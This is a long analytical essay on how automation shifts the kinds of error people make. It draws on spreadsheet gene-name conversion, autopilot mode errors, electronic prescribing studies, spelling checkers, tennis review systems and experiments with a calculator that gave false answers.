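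The computer's language matters too. AGO2 became a date in August in a few papers, perhaps because *agosto* is August in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. The name jun-1 became 31 May, apparently because the spreadsheet read it as June minus one. Users can't easily learn which programs are safe. In 2016, Ziemann and colleagues reported that Google Sheets left gene names unchanged and that LibreOffice converted them, but five years later Abeysooriya and colleagues found the reverse.

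The committee that names human genes eventually changed some names because Excel was converting them to dates. *The importance of being the HGNC* reports that 27 genes were renamed, with MARCH1 becoming MARCHF1, and that many users had no idea Excel was making the conversion. Other species have vulnerable gene names too. When Abeysooriya and colleagues loaded the gene names of several hundred species into Excel, 1,544 names turned into dates.

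In October 2023, Microsoft broadly released a setting that prevents such conversions, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023). Fifadra, the product manager responsible, explains in the post *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* that users can turn off conversion to dates, except while a macro (a small program inside the spreadsheet) is running. Excel still converts by default, so the setting protects only people who already know they need it.

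Renaming genes can't repair old files in which two names have already become the same date. MARCH1 and another gene, MARC1, both turn into Mar-01, and the cell doesn't show which gene was originally entered. The repair tool in *Gene Updater* corrected 22 of the 28 affected files and failed on those that contained Mar-01 or Mar-02 with no other information about the gene.

Some scientists argue that these errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions. Abeysooriya and colleagues reply that the errors are a symptom of a larger problem, which is that large spreadsheets hide errors of every kind. The counts support the narrower point that authors, reviewers and editors all miss an error that anyone would recognise on sight, but they don't measure how many conclusions were wrong. Software can also drop data without warning. Abeysooriya, in *Genomics has a spreadsheet problem*, recalls that Public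 Health England lost 16,000 test results during the COVID-19 pandemic after using an old Excel file format.

Automatic spelling correction makes the same kind of substitution in ordinary prose. Suppose somebody types "We will definately come" and the software changes it to "We will defiantly come". Any reader could see the mistake in the original and recognize the intended word, but the new sentence means something else and has no misspelling to reveal the error.

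This substitution is harder to find than a converted gene name. A spreadsheet accepts a date in a column of gene names, but a biologist will see that it is wrong, and sorting the column brings all the dates to the top. "Defiantly" is a real word, so a second spelling check will not flag it, and only a reader who follows the sense of the sentence will notice it.

### The right action in the wrong mode

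Many machines respond differently to the same action depending on the mode they are in, as a keyboard does when Caps Lock is on. A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another.

Wiener reprinted a first officer's account of such an error during an approach to Atlanta. The aircraft was following the radio beams of an instrument landing system. One beam, the localizer, keeps an aircraft in line with the runway, and another, the glide slope, gives the angle of descent. At 5,000 feet, about 15 nautical miles from the airfield, the autopilot had captured the localizer and was ready to start down the glide slope.

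Company procedure required the captain to set the heading to fly if the crew abandoned the landing, so the captain turned the heading knob to 340 degrees. The knob was also a button, and the captain unknowingly pushed it in far enough to engage "heading hold", in which the autopilot holds the current heading instead of following the localizer. The aircraft began to drift to the right.

The mode label on the display changed from "LOC TRK" to "HDG HLD", but neither pilot saw it. The bar that tells pilots whether to bank left or right stayed centred. While the autopilot was tracking the localizer, a centred bar meant that the aircraft was lined up with the runway. In heading hold, it meant only that the nose was pointing in the chosen direction. The drift was too small to see on the navigation map at its 20-mile scale.

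The first officer noticed the problem when the glide slope pointer moved past the position where the aircraft should have begun to descend, but the aircraft stayed level. The first officer looked at the mode label, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a more sensitive display, which showed the localizer pointer at the end of its scale. At that moment the controller called to say that they were drifting into the approach path for the parallel runway. The crew turned back, lined up with the runway again and continued the approach without further trouble.

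Pushing the knob was a slip, and the mode error came after it. The crew kept monitoring the approach as if the autopilot were tracking the localizer. If it had been, they would have been right to find the centred bar reassuring.

A pilot flying an approach by hand drifts a little to either side and has to keep watching the localizer pointer to stay in line with the runway. The autopilot removes these small deviations, and the pilot no longer has to watch the pointer to steer. The autopilot can then hold a steady heading away from the runway, and the steady flight gives no sign of trouble.

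The first officer wanted aircraft makers to stop using knobs with several functions. This aircraft had three of them. That change would make it harder to engage heading hold by accident, but a crew could still lose track of a mode they had chosen on purpose.

Mode errors also occur with machines that nobody thinks of as having modes. In the interviews by Alshahrani and colleagues, a senior doctor described having one patient's record open when a nurse reported that another patient's heart rate was 200. Still thinking about the open record, the doctor ordered a beta-blocker (a drug that slows the heart) for the wrong patient. The same clicks would have been correct with the other record open. With paper charts, the doctor would have had to fetch the other patient's chart, and fetching it would have been an incidental check on whose it was. The software removes that check by letting doctors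 prescribe for anyone from any screen.

### One mistake in every record

A clerk who copies a figure into a hundred records by hand may get two or three of them wrong. In a spreadsheet, the clerk enters a formula once and the software repeats it in every row. This removes the copying errors, but a mistake in the formula affects all hundred records.

This changes how errors add up. Suppose an office converts 100 invoices into another currency. When clerks do this by hand, a typical result is off by 10 units, as often too high as too low, and the clerks' mistakes are independent. A spreadsheet then replaces the clerks, but somebody has entered a slightly wrong exchange rate, so every result is 3 units too high.

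| Typical size of the error in | By hand | Spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| One invoice | 10 | 3 |
| The average of 100 invoices | 1 | 3 |
| The total of 100 invoices | 100 | 300 |
| The average of 10,000 invoices | 0.1 | 3 |

Independent errors partly cancel in an average, because some are too high and others too low. If one result is typically off by *s*, the average of *n* results is typically off by *s* divided by the square root of *n*. For example, if each of 100 invoices is typically off by 10, their average is typically off by 1. An error shared by all the records doesn't shrink, however many records there are.

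The spreadsheet therefore makes each customer's invoice more accurate, off by 3 instead of 10, but makes the error in the office's total three times as large. Which matters more depends on how people use the records. A statistician who wants an average benefits when errors cancel out, but a patient whose own dose is wrong does not.

Errors made by hand are not always independent either. Several clerks may have learned the same bad habit or may use the same outdated rate table. If *r* is the correlation between any two clerks' errors, from 0 for none to 1 for identical errors, the typical error of the average is

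*s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*).

With 100 invoices and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to 3.3, more than three times the figure for independent errors and slightly worse than the spreadsheet. Ten thousand invoices would reduce it only to about 3.2. So even a small correlation between errors removes most of the benefit of averaging.

People often find mistakes by looking for the record that differs from the others, which also doesn't work when every record shares the same error. If all the invoices are 3 units too high, none of them stands out, and the office has to check them against an outside figure, such as the published exchange rate. Once somebody finds the mistake, though, correcting one cell fixes every invoice, whereas independent slips have to be found one at a time.

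The 1950 United States census shows how a mistake in a record can affect every field after it. A U.S. Census Bureau picture caption describes an employee making punched cards from a completed census form. Machines then sorted and counted the cards. According to a 1955 Bureau account quoted in *Revealing Codes in the 1950 Census, Pt. 2*, each position on a card could hold only a digit from 0 to 9 or the letter X or V. Clerks therefore first had to turn every answer into one of these symbols. In the list reproduced in HistoryForge's *Marital Status Codes*, 1 stands for married, 2 for widowed and 5 for never married.

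The demographers Ansley Coale and Frederick Stephan noticed implausible numbers of very young widowed people in the published tables. In *The Case of the Indians and the Teen-Age Widows* (1962), they traced these numbers to a small fraction of cards punched one column too far to the right.

A simplified card shows how this could happen. Suppose it has one column for sex (1 for male), two for age and one for marital status (1 for married, 2 for widowed). A married man of 42 is punched as 1, 4, 2, 1. If the operator starts one column late, the 1 for male lands in the first age column, the 4 in the second and the 2 under marital status, so the machine counts him as a widowed 14-year-old.

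Each of these digits is a valid code in its new column, so the machine would not have rejected the card. A clerk tallying the forms by hand would have read "married" and "42", and could hardly have turned them into a 14-year-old widower with a single slip.

The effect on the tables depends on how rare the false category is. If there are a million men like this one and operators shift one card in 10,000, the count of 42-year-old married men falls by 100, or 0.01%, which nobody would notice. The count of 14-year-old widowers rises by the same 100. Since there are hardly any real ones, most of those in the table are false, and there are almost no cards that could be shifted out of the category to offset the errors, so slips by different operators all raise the count.

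Some manual methods stopped a mistake from repeating because the paper ran out. In *Defining electronic-prescribing and infusion-related medication errors in paediatric intensive care*, Howlett, Cleary and Breatnach (2018) point out that a paper medication chart fills up after a set number of days, and staff then have to rewrite it. Rewriting can introduce copying mistakes, but it also makes someone go through the list, with a chance to ask whether the patient still needs each drug. In the electronic system at their Dublin hospital, an order remains active for the patient's whole stay unless someone discontinues it.

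### Who makes the error when a default is wrong

Default values make these categories harder to separate. In one case from the interviews by Alshahrani and colleagues, a patient was taking 10 mg of baclofen, a muscle relaxant, as a tablet once a day. Staff changed the order to a liquid because the patient had trouble swallowing. The software then filled in its standard dose for the liquid, 5 mg three times a day, and nobody corrected it, so the daily dose rose by half to 15 mg.

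A wrong default dose is partly a substitution, because the software put a valid dose in place of the intended one. It is also like a wrong selection, because the prescriber could have chosen another dose but left the default unchanged. If the software offers every prescriber the same default, the mistake can recur in other patients.

Clinicians find it difficult to decide whether such cases are errors. Howlett and colleagues asked 37 doctors, nurses and pharmacists to score 17 situations from 1 (definitely not an error) to 9 (definitely an error). The panel agreed in the first round on all six that involved infusion pumps, such as programming the wrong rate, with a median score of 9. In another situation, a prescriber ordered the wrong form of a drug, such as a tablet instead of a liquid, by not changing the default. It took three rounds and a video demonstration before the scores were close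 enough to count as agreement that this was an error. The median was 7 in every round and only the spread narrowed, perhaps partly because seven of the 37 had dropped out by the third.

The panel decided whether this was an error, but not who made it. The prescriber left a dose that was wrong for this patient. Whoever set up the software may also have erred, unless 5 mg three times a day is right for most people who start on the liquid. In that case it is a reasonable default that needed changing here. If it is wrong for most of them, the designer made the original mistake, as Bainbridge warned that designers do, and the prescribers failed to catch it.

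The user's share of the blame also depends on what the user could see. The new baclofen dose was on the screen. When a biologist pasted 20,000 gene names into Excel, it showed no message that a few had changed, and until 2023 it had no general setting to prevent such changes. Abeysooriya and colleagues partly blame software developers for this reason. They also blame researchers, and say in the developers' defence that spreadsheets were never meant for data on this scale.

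For preventing errors, asking which change would have stopped them is more useful than asking who was to blame. Another doctor in the interviews described patients who know that they take bisoprolol, a heart drug, but not how much. Doctors who can't get hold of the patient's records then "just go with the default". On a paper form the dose would be blank, and they would have to find it out, decide on one or leave the gap for others to see. The default fills the space, so the next person to read the order can't tell that nobody knew the dose. Removing the default would make the gap visible again, but prescribers would then have to type every dose, and some would misplace the decimal point.

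## Whether errors are moved or removed: the measurements

To judge whether a change such as removing a default dose is worthwhile, someone has to count each kind of error before and after the change, preferably also in a similar place where nothing changed. Most such counts come from hospitals, where a pharmacist can check handwritten and electronic prescriptions against the same list of errors.

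### Prescriptions on paper and on screen

Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, followed six wards at two teaching hospitals in Sydney while three of the wards moved from paper charts to software. At Hospital A, a geriatric ward switched and three other wards stayed on paper as controls. At Hospital B, a psychiatric ward and a cardiology ward switched to a different product, and a change of plan left no control ward. The wards were not assigned at random, and Hospital A started with its geriatric ward partly because a clinical leader there was willing.

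Three pharmacists from outside the hospitals checked the charts daily for at least a month before and after the change. They separated procedural errors, where an order was incomplete or unclear or broke legal rules, from clinical errors, such as a wrong drug or dose. They included mistakes that the ward's own pharmacist had already corrected, so the figures measure how many errors were made rather than how many went uncorrected.

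| Errors per admission, the three wards that changed | Paper | Electronic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 4.06 | 1.64 | −60% |
| Procedural | 3.03 | 0.25 | −92% |
| Clinical | 1.02 | 1.39 | +36% |
| Clinical, leaving out those due to the software | 1.02 | 0.83 | −19% |
| Serious, of either kind | 0.25 | 0.14 | −44% |

Total errors fell by 57.5% to 66.1% on the wards that used the software and by 11% to 20% on the control wards, where none of the falls was statistically significant. The software prevents most procedural errors almost by definition, because its text is always legible and it can reject an order with an empty field.

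The reviewers attributed 358 of the 1,029 remaining errors (34.8%) to the software. They did so only when its design had contributed and another cause, such as a doctor's lack of knowledge, seemed unlikely. Nearly all of the 358 were clinical errors, and without them the clinical error rate would have fallen to 0.83.

That last figure comes from subtraction, and it doesn't show what the doctors would have done on paper. Some who picked the wrong route for a drug from a menu might have written down the wrong route by hand. The counts by kind suggest that part of the change was replacement:

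| Errors per admission | Paper | Electronic, other causes | Electronic, due to the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, Hospital A | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Wrong drug, Hospital B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Wrong route, Hospital A | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Wrong route, Hospital B | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Wrong strength, Hospital A | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Wrong strength, Hospital B | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

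The three wards together had about five wrong-drug errors per 100 admissions both before and after the change. Afterwards, 24 of the 31 wrong-drug errors were due to the software, for example because a doctor had clicked the neighbouring line of a menu, so it is fair to say that this kind of error was moved. Wrong-strength errors almost disappeared at Hospital A but roughly quadrupled at Hospital B, so much depends on how each system presents its choices.

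Timing errors show that paper can have the same effect. Hospital B's software filled in 8 a.m. for a morning dose of metformin, a diabetes drug that patients should take with food, although breakfast was at 7. Doctors had to change the time and often didn't, and timing errors there rose from 0.03 to 0.26 per admission. Westbrook and colleagues blame the design for these errors but counted them separately from the 358, so the software's share may be more than a third. On Hospital A's control wards, timing errors rose from 0.12 to 0.26 without any software, probably because a new paper chart prompted doctors to specify times, which gave them more to get wrong.

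### Serious errors

In Sydney, serious errors fell by 44% on the wards that changed and by 17% on the control wards, where the fall was not statistically significant. If automation makes large errors more common, serious errors should have risen on the wards that changed. Westbrook and colleagues called an error serious if it was likely to cause at least a longer hospital stay, surgery or a lasting loss of bodily function. Only 11 of the 358 errors due to the software were serious.

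Procedural errors accounted for about two thirds of the fall. Serious procedural errors dropped from 81 to 3, presumably because nurses no longer had to guess at illegible or incomplete orders. Serious clinical errors fell by 23% per admission, which was not statistically significant and was close to the 21% fall on the control wards. So the software seems to have prevented the serious consequences of bad paperwork, but there is little sign that it prevented serious mistakes about the treatment itself.

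Serious errors nevertheless rose as a share of all errors, from 6.2% when the wards used paper to 8.5% afterwards, while on the control wards their share stayed at just under 4%.

Some of the riskiest prescriptions stayed on paper. Both hospitals kept paper orders for infusions of heparin, which prevents blood clots, and Hospital B also kept them for insulin, chemotherapy and warfarin. A tenfold overdose of any of these drugs can kill, but the study can't show what would happen if doctors ordered them on screen.

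### The same number, a larger share

*Prescribing errors in children* (Satir, Pfiffner and colleagues, 2023) gives an even clearer example of a share that rises without anything getting worse. It compared 500 randomly chosen patients at Zurich's children's hospital from late 2018 with 500 from late 2019. The hospital introduced electronic ordering in March 2019. A pharmacist reviewed what doctors prescribed in each patient's first 24 hours on the ward.

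| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 2,299 | 2,723 |
| All errors | 1,802 | 683 |
| All errors per 100 prescriptions | 78.4 | 25.1 |
| Dose-selection errors | 203 | 203 |
| Dose-selection errors as a share of all errors | 11.3% | 29.7% |
| Dose-selection errors per 100 prescriptions | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Dose-selection errors per 100 patients | 40.6 | 40.6 |

Dose-selection errors include doses that are too high, too low, or given too often or too rarely. There were 203 of them in each period, but their share of all errors nearly tripled because errors involving missing or wrong information, such as an order that doesn't give the form of the drug, fell from 1,452 to 305.

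The fall in the error rate per prescription, from 8.8 to 7.5, was not statistically significant. It may partly reflect how the software counted prescriptions, because changing a dose often created a new prescription line without adding a drug. The error rate per patient avoids this problem, and it didn't change. There was no particular reason for it to improve, because doctors had used the same online dosing guide before the change and the new system did not check doses automatically.

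Satir and colleagues also graded how much harm each error could have done. Potentially harmful errors grew as a share of all errors, from 23.5% to 42%, but their rate fell from 18.4 to 10.5 per 100 prescriptions. Nearly 90% of that drop came from the category for missing or wrong information, much as in Sydney. The rate of potentially harmful dosing errors barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.2.

These severity grades are not very reliable. A second pharmacist graded 50 of the patients and agreed with the first little more often than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.158, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The first pharmacist graded both periods, so a tendency to be strict or lenient would have distorted the comparison only if it differed between the electronic orders and the earlier ones. The study also understates the difference between handwritten and electronic prescribing, because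 only 39% of the earlier prescriptions were handwritten. Doctors had typed the rest into partly structured charts.

### The case that automation removes error

Automation can introduce new kinds of error and still greatly reduce the total. *The impact of health information technology on prescribing errors in hospitals* (Devin, Cleary and Cullinan, 2020) reviewed 35 studies that compared electronic prescribing with paper. In 31 of them, researchers had noticed errors that the technology itself produced, most often duplicate orders and wrong selections. Yet the median odds ratio was 0.24, a 76% fall in the odds of an error. If 20 in 100 paper prescriptions contained an error, a fall of that size would leave about 6 in 100. In roughly three quarters of the studies, the odds fell by at least 43%.

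Errors that come from a design can also be easier to correct, as with a faulty spreadsheet formula. Westbrook and colleagues think minor changes, such as putting the most common choice first in a menu, would prevent many of the 358 errors. By contrast, error rates on the control wards changed little over two years, despite safety campaigns against medication errors during that time.

The benefit doesn't necessarily extend to steps that people still do by hand. *An Observational Study of the Impact of a Computerized Physician Order Entry* also covers dispensing, the step after prescribing, on an orthopaedic ward. Dispensing errors fell from 35.3% to 31.9% of the drugs concerned, a difference that chance could explain. Dispensing of drugs that nobody had ordered fell from 4.8% to 1.3%, but omissions, the most common error, did not decrease.

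### Whether fewer errors mean less harm

A count of errors gives a prescription that omits the drug's form the same weight as a fatal overdose. Devin and colleagues did not examine harm, and many of the studies in their review counted incomplete prescriptions together with wrong doses. In the invented office described earlier, a machine removed 93% of the errors but only 16% of the harm. Something similar could be true in the reviewed studies, even with a median odds ratio of 0.24.

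Serious errors also fell in the Sydney study, which answers part of this objection. For total harm from serious errors to stay the same, the average serious error would have to do about 1.8 times as much harm as before. That is possible, because the "serious" grade covers everything from a longer hospital stay to death, but the results contain no evidence of it.

Checking could also have become worse. Suppose staff caught half of the serious errors on paper. The same number would get through on screen only if staff caught about one in ten there. A decline that large would cancel the gain, and a smaller one would reduce it.

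All these grades are judgements about what an error did or could have done. Counts of injuries and deaths are closer to what matters. *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)*, a paper on how to analyse complicated treatments and programmes, summarises 20 trials of electronic prescribing for children. Of the 15 that measured medication errors, nine found a significant fall. The other six found changes that could be due to chance, four of them falls and two of them small rises. The evidence also suggested that electronic prescribing can reduce deaths and injuries from drugs, but three studies pointed to possible additional harm, and one found a statistically significant rise in deaths after the system arrived.

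A new system can delay treatment or take staff away from patients, so a rise in deaths need not come from mistaken prescriptions. Someone deciding whether to install the system would still want to include those effects, which a count of prescribing errors leaves out.

### No count of tenfold errors

None of these hospital studies gives a separate count of tenfold errors before and after the change. Westbrook and colleagues have categories for wrong strength, wrong dose and wrong unit, and Satir and colleagues have one for doses that are too high, but neither study separates a dose 30% too high from one ten times too high.

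The closest evidence is in Devin and colleagues' notes on individual studies. Potts and colleagues, at an American intensive care unit for children, found dose errors in electronic orders that involved stray decimal points or missing body weights. Shulman and colleagues, at a British intensive care unit, found that overdose errors increased and that some could have caused serious injury or death. Both units adopted the software to reduce prescribing errors overall, and their results show that it can leave or create dangerous doses. They don't show whether tenfold errors became more common.

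Detecting a change in the rate of tenfold errors would take a very large study. If one paper prescription in 1,000 contained such an error and software doubled the rate, a study the size of the one in Zurich would find, on average, two or three errors before the change and about five after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need pharmacists to read about 23,500 prescriptions from each period, around nine times as many as in Zurich.

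### Misspellings and wrong words

Spelling checkers allow a rougher comparison. In 1984, when almost all American students wrote by hand, Robert Connors and Andrea Lunsford collected first-year college papers and had 3,000 of them searched for errors. Lunsford and Lunsford (2008) repeated the study in *Mistakes Are a Fact of Life* with 877 papers, nearly all written on a word processor.

Misspellings were the most common mistake in 1984, about three times as frequent as any other. In the later sample they made up only 6.5% of errors. Wrong words rose from 7.8% to 13.7% and became the most common error. Some wrong words came from the substitutions described in the previous section, as when a student who meant "frantic" apparently accepted the spelling checker's suggestion of "fanatic". Others came from a thesaurus or poor proofreading.

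Lunsford and Lunsford conclude that student errors "are not more prevalent — they are only different", because the rate per 100 words had barely changed since 1917. But the figure for 1984 leaves out misspellings, which Connors and Lunsford analysed separately. They can be added back approximately by taking three times the most common other error, a missing comma, which occurred 3,299 times. With the average length of the papers, this gives the following rates:

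| Errors per 10,000 words | 1984 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | about 78 | 16 |
| Wrong words | 18 | 34 |
| All errors except misspellings | 226 | 230 |
| All errors | about 304 | 245 |

By this estimate, total errors fell by about a fifth. Wrong words nearly doubled. But even if software caused the whole increase, students avoided almost four misspellings for each additional wrong word.

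The increase itself is uncertain. The later study counted some wrong prepositions as wrong words, while the earlier study gave wrong or missing prepositions their own category. Adding that category to the wrong words raises the 1984 rate to about 30 per 10,000 words, close to the 34 of 2006. By 2006, students had also moved from personal stories to longer, argumentative papers, which call for less familiar vocabulary, and the later sample included papers by students whose first language was not English.

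Neither study measured the harm that errors caused, and one wrong word might do more harm than four misspellings. An error in a student essay usually leads to a lower mark at worst, but one in a contract or a set of instructions could do much more harm.

### Umpires under review

Machines can also change the mistakes people make by checking their decisions. In professional tennis, officials call a ball in or out by eye. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a call, which is then decided by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs the ball's path. At some tournaments, Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed before players could challenge calls. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) uses Hawk-Eye's records to compare the officials' first calls in 109 matches without review and 589 with it.

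With review, officials were more willing to call close balls in. Without it, they wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, and with it that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 percentage points lower with review.

The rules give officials a reason for this, because a wrong "out" call stops play. After the correction, the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. Correcting a wrong "in" call during a rally only settles who won the point. Within a match, officials also shifted away from whichever mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and the shift was larger after a wrong "out" call.

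The prospect of correction did not make officials careless. For balls within 100 millimetres of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, though this difference could be due to chance. The change in the kind of error is better supported but not certain, since most matches without review took place earlier and at a different mix of tournaments. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the pattern was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

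They also calculated when the mix of mistakes would matter more than their number. If both kinds of uncorrected mistake are equally harmful and corrections do no harm, the officials' adjustment makes review worth about 32% more than if they had kept calling as before. But if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, the adjustment makes review worth less, even though fewer mistakes remain.

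### Two cockpits

*The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication*, a 1991 report by Wiener, Curry and four others, tested the Wiener-Curry hypothesis more directly. It compared volunteer airline crews in simulators of two related aircraft, the DC-9-30, which had a traditional cockpit, and the MD-88, which had a more automated one with computer displays.

According to Wiener, two independent analyses found no significant difference in the severity of errors. Any other differences in performance were small and favored the crews of the older aircraft, who also rated their workload as lower. The test therefore supported neither the idea that automation makes errors more severe nor the hope that it improves a crew's performance.

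This null result is evidence against a large difference in the severity of everyday errors. If the automated cockpit regularly led to much worse mistakes, some would probably have appeared in the simulated flights. The second set of ratings also makes it less likely that the graders missed a difference. But both analyses used the same small sample of crews, so a real difference could have been too small to reach statistical significance.

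The comparison is much weaker for rare blunders, which the hypothesis is mostly about. Suppose that a crew makes a disastrous entry on one flight in 1,000 with the old cockpit and on one in 500 with the new one. If 20 crews fly each simulator once, there is a 94% chance that nobody makes such an entry in either. The study would then find no difference, although the new cockpit doubles the rate of disastrous entries.

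### The verdict on each claim

The best-supported claim is that large errors make up a rising share of all errors. This was true in both hospital studies that graded severity, because minor errors fell faster than serious ones.

Serious prescribing errors as a whole became rarer in Sydney and Zurich, so the claim that errors become more numerous with automation does not hold for them. Some kinds of error did increase on some systems, such as wrong strengths at Hospital B. Whether tenfold errors increased is unknown, because none of these studies counted them separately.

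The claim that total harm rises has the least support. Most hospital evidence points to less harm, but it relies heavily on severity grades. The study that found more deaths suggests that results may differ between installations.

| Study | Share of large errors rises | Number of large errors rises | Total harm rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westbrook and colleagues | Supports: 6.2% to 8.5% serious | Against: serious errors down 44% | Against, if the grades are right |
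| Satir and colleagues | Supports: 23.5% to 42% potentially harmful | Against: 18.4 to 10.5 per 100 prescriptions | Weakly against, because graders disagreed |
| Devin and colleagues | Not measured | Unclear: all errors fell, but overdoses rose in one study | Not measured |
| *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)* | Not measured | Not measured separately | Mostly against, but deaths rose in one study |
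| *An Observational Study of the Impact of a Computerized Physician Order Entry* | Not measured | Not measured separately | Not measured |
| Lunsford and Lunsford | Wrong words up from 7.8% to 13.7%, but size not measured | Wrong words probably up, but size not measured | Not measured |
| Almog and colleagues | Kind of mistake changed, but size not measured | No rise in total mistakes | Depends on the cost of each kind |
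| *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication* | No support: severity did not differ significantly | Too rare to test in a simulator | Not measured |

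## Why a wrong result does not look wrong

In the hospital studies, pharmacists read the orders to find errors. People rarely read that closely in ordinary work, so a wrong figure often goes uncorrected unless somebody happens to notice it. They may notice it because they estimated the answer and compared it with the result, or because the result is odd enough to catch their attention when they aren't looking for a mistake.

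*When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) uses the term "passive threshold" for how odd a result must be before a person notices it without trying. The paper cites research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating it and seldom reviewed it afterwards. The estimation study, from 1982, looked at sixth-graders, so it doesn't show what an experienced nurse or engineer does. But if most people estimate only when their tool requires it, as a slide rule did, then the wrong results that calculator users catch will mostly be the ones that look odd.

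### A calculator that gave false answers

LaCour and colleagues programmed an on-screen calculator to show wrong answers, to find out how odd a result has to look before people suspect it. They cite earlier studies that used this method, including a 1998 paper by Glasgow and Reys on the authority college students give calculators.

The first study had 240 undergraduates at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, who believed they were testing a tutoring program. Each solved six problems and could use the calculator. For half of them, the calculator added 15% to two answers, showing 60 instead of 52 for 1,994 − 1,942 and 648 instead of 563.83 for 6,766 ÷ 12. The researchers counted students as suspicious of an answer if they typed the problem in again, or if they saw the false answer but entered the correct one. Students with a normal calculator almost never typed these problems twice, so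 retyping one is a reasonable sign of doubt.

When the program asked for comments at the end, only four of the 120 students who had used the false calculator said they suspected it. An answer of 60 was impossible, because a number ending in 4 minus a number ending in 2 must end in 2. People are sensitive to such rules when they judge whether a sum is right, but most of these students either didn't know this one or didn't apply it to the display.

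For the second and third studies, at Texas Tech University, LaCour and colleagues added 120% instead of 15%. In pilot tests, additions of 30%, 60% and 90% had not raised suspicion much. They also included two problems on which the false answer broke a rule of arithmetic. The third study repeated the second but offered a prize for good performance. These are the students who showed suspicion, out of those who used the calculator on each problem:

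| Problem and correct answer | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3, with a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 = 52 | 60 shown: 20 of 94 (21%) | 114 shown: 53 of 87 (61%) | 114 shown: 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 = 563.83 | 648 shown: 8 of 109 (7%) | About 1,240 shown: 16 of 110 (15%) | About 1,240 shown: 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 = 63 | Not included | −63 shown: 42 of 72 (58%) | −63 shown: 29 of 75 (39%) |
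| 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | Not included | 3.45 shown: 26 of 99 (26%) | 3.45 shown: 36 of 94 (38%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts, because two of the percentages printed for the third study don't match its counts. The paper gives 52.21% for 53 of 96 and 38.30% for 28 of 94. The second is the correct percentage for 36 of 94, the count for the last problem, so someone may have miscopied either the percentage or the count.

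### What made an answer look odd

The size of the error mattered less than the table suggests. When LaCour and colleagues compared the studies, the larger error raised suspicion significantly only among students who saw the problems in real-world wording. Half of the students saw the subtraction as "What is 1,994 minus 1,942?" and half saw a question about the age of a grandmother born in 1942. An age of 114 is hard to believe, but nothing about 114 stands out as the answer to a bare subtraction. The real-world wording made no significant difference in the first study, perhaps because a grandmother of 60 is as believable as one of 52. It multiplied the odds of suspicion by about eight in the second study and also increased suspicion in the third.

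Students with better number skills, measured by 28 further questions, were more likely to be suspicious in all three studies. Each of these questions they got right raised the odds of suspicion by 13% to 27%. They were no less likely to use the calculator, even for −9 × −7, so their advantage was in judging the answer. Students can only judge an answer by rules they know. The second study asked for −5.25², which is negative because, by convention, the square comes before the minus sign. Only 7 of 120 students gave a negative number. The calculator worked normally on this problem, but a student who believed that the two minus signs cancel had no reason to doubt a positive answer.

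The prize, a 5-dollar gift card for 12 of the students in the top 15%, doesn't seem to have made students more suspicious. Those who could win it scored about two points higher on the 28 questions than students in the earlier studies, which suggests they tried harder. However, LaCour and colleagues did not assign students at random to a study with or without a prize, and some of the earlier students came from another university. The overall difference in suspicion between the second and third studies was not significant, so students can apparently try harder at arithmetic without distrusting the calculator more. Students who did become suspicious went on using it about as often as before.

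The study bears only indirectly on misplaced decimal points, because its false answers were off by less than a factor of ten. Adding 120% makes a number 2.2 times too large, and even 3.45 is less than eight times the correct 0.45. A tenfold error might be easier to notice, for example when it gives a person's age as 520. But a tenfold error in the division would give 5,638, which still lies between 12 and 6,766. LaCour and colleagues note that their false answers to this problem also lay between those numbers, and most students accepted them. The error closest to a misplaced decimal point was 3.45. The product of two numbers below 1 cannot be more than 1, yet roughly two thirds of the students who got this answer, across the two studies, showed no suspicion.

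Retyping the problem didn't help these students either, because the calculator repeated the false answer. Outside the laboratory, retyping usually reveals a typing mistake, but not a wrong choice of calculation.

### Automation bias

A calculator user has to supply the evidence that an answer is wrong. In a cockpit or control room, another instrument often shows this evidence, but people sometimes follow the machine anyway. This tendency to follow a machine despite other available evidence, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. People miss an event because the machine did not signal it, or they follow wrong advice although another source contradicts it.

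*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested whether people make such errors because of the machine or would have missed the same events without it. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone.

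Half of the students also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. Only the missed events allow a direct comparison between the two groups, because students without the aid received no advice.

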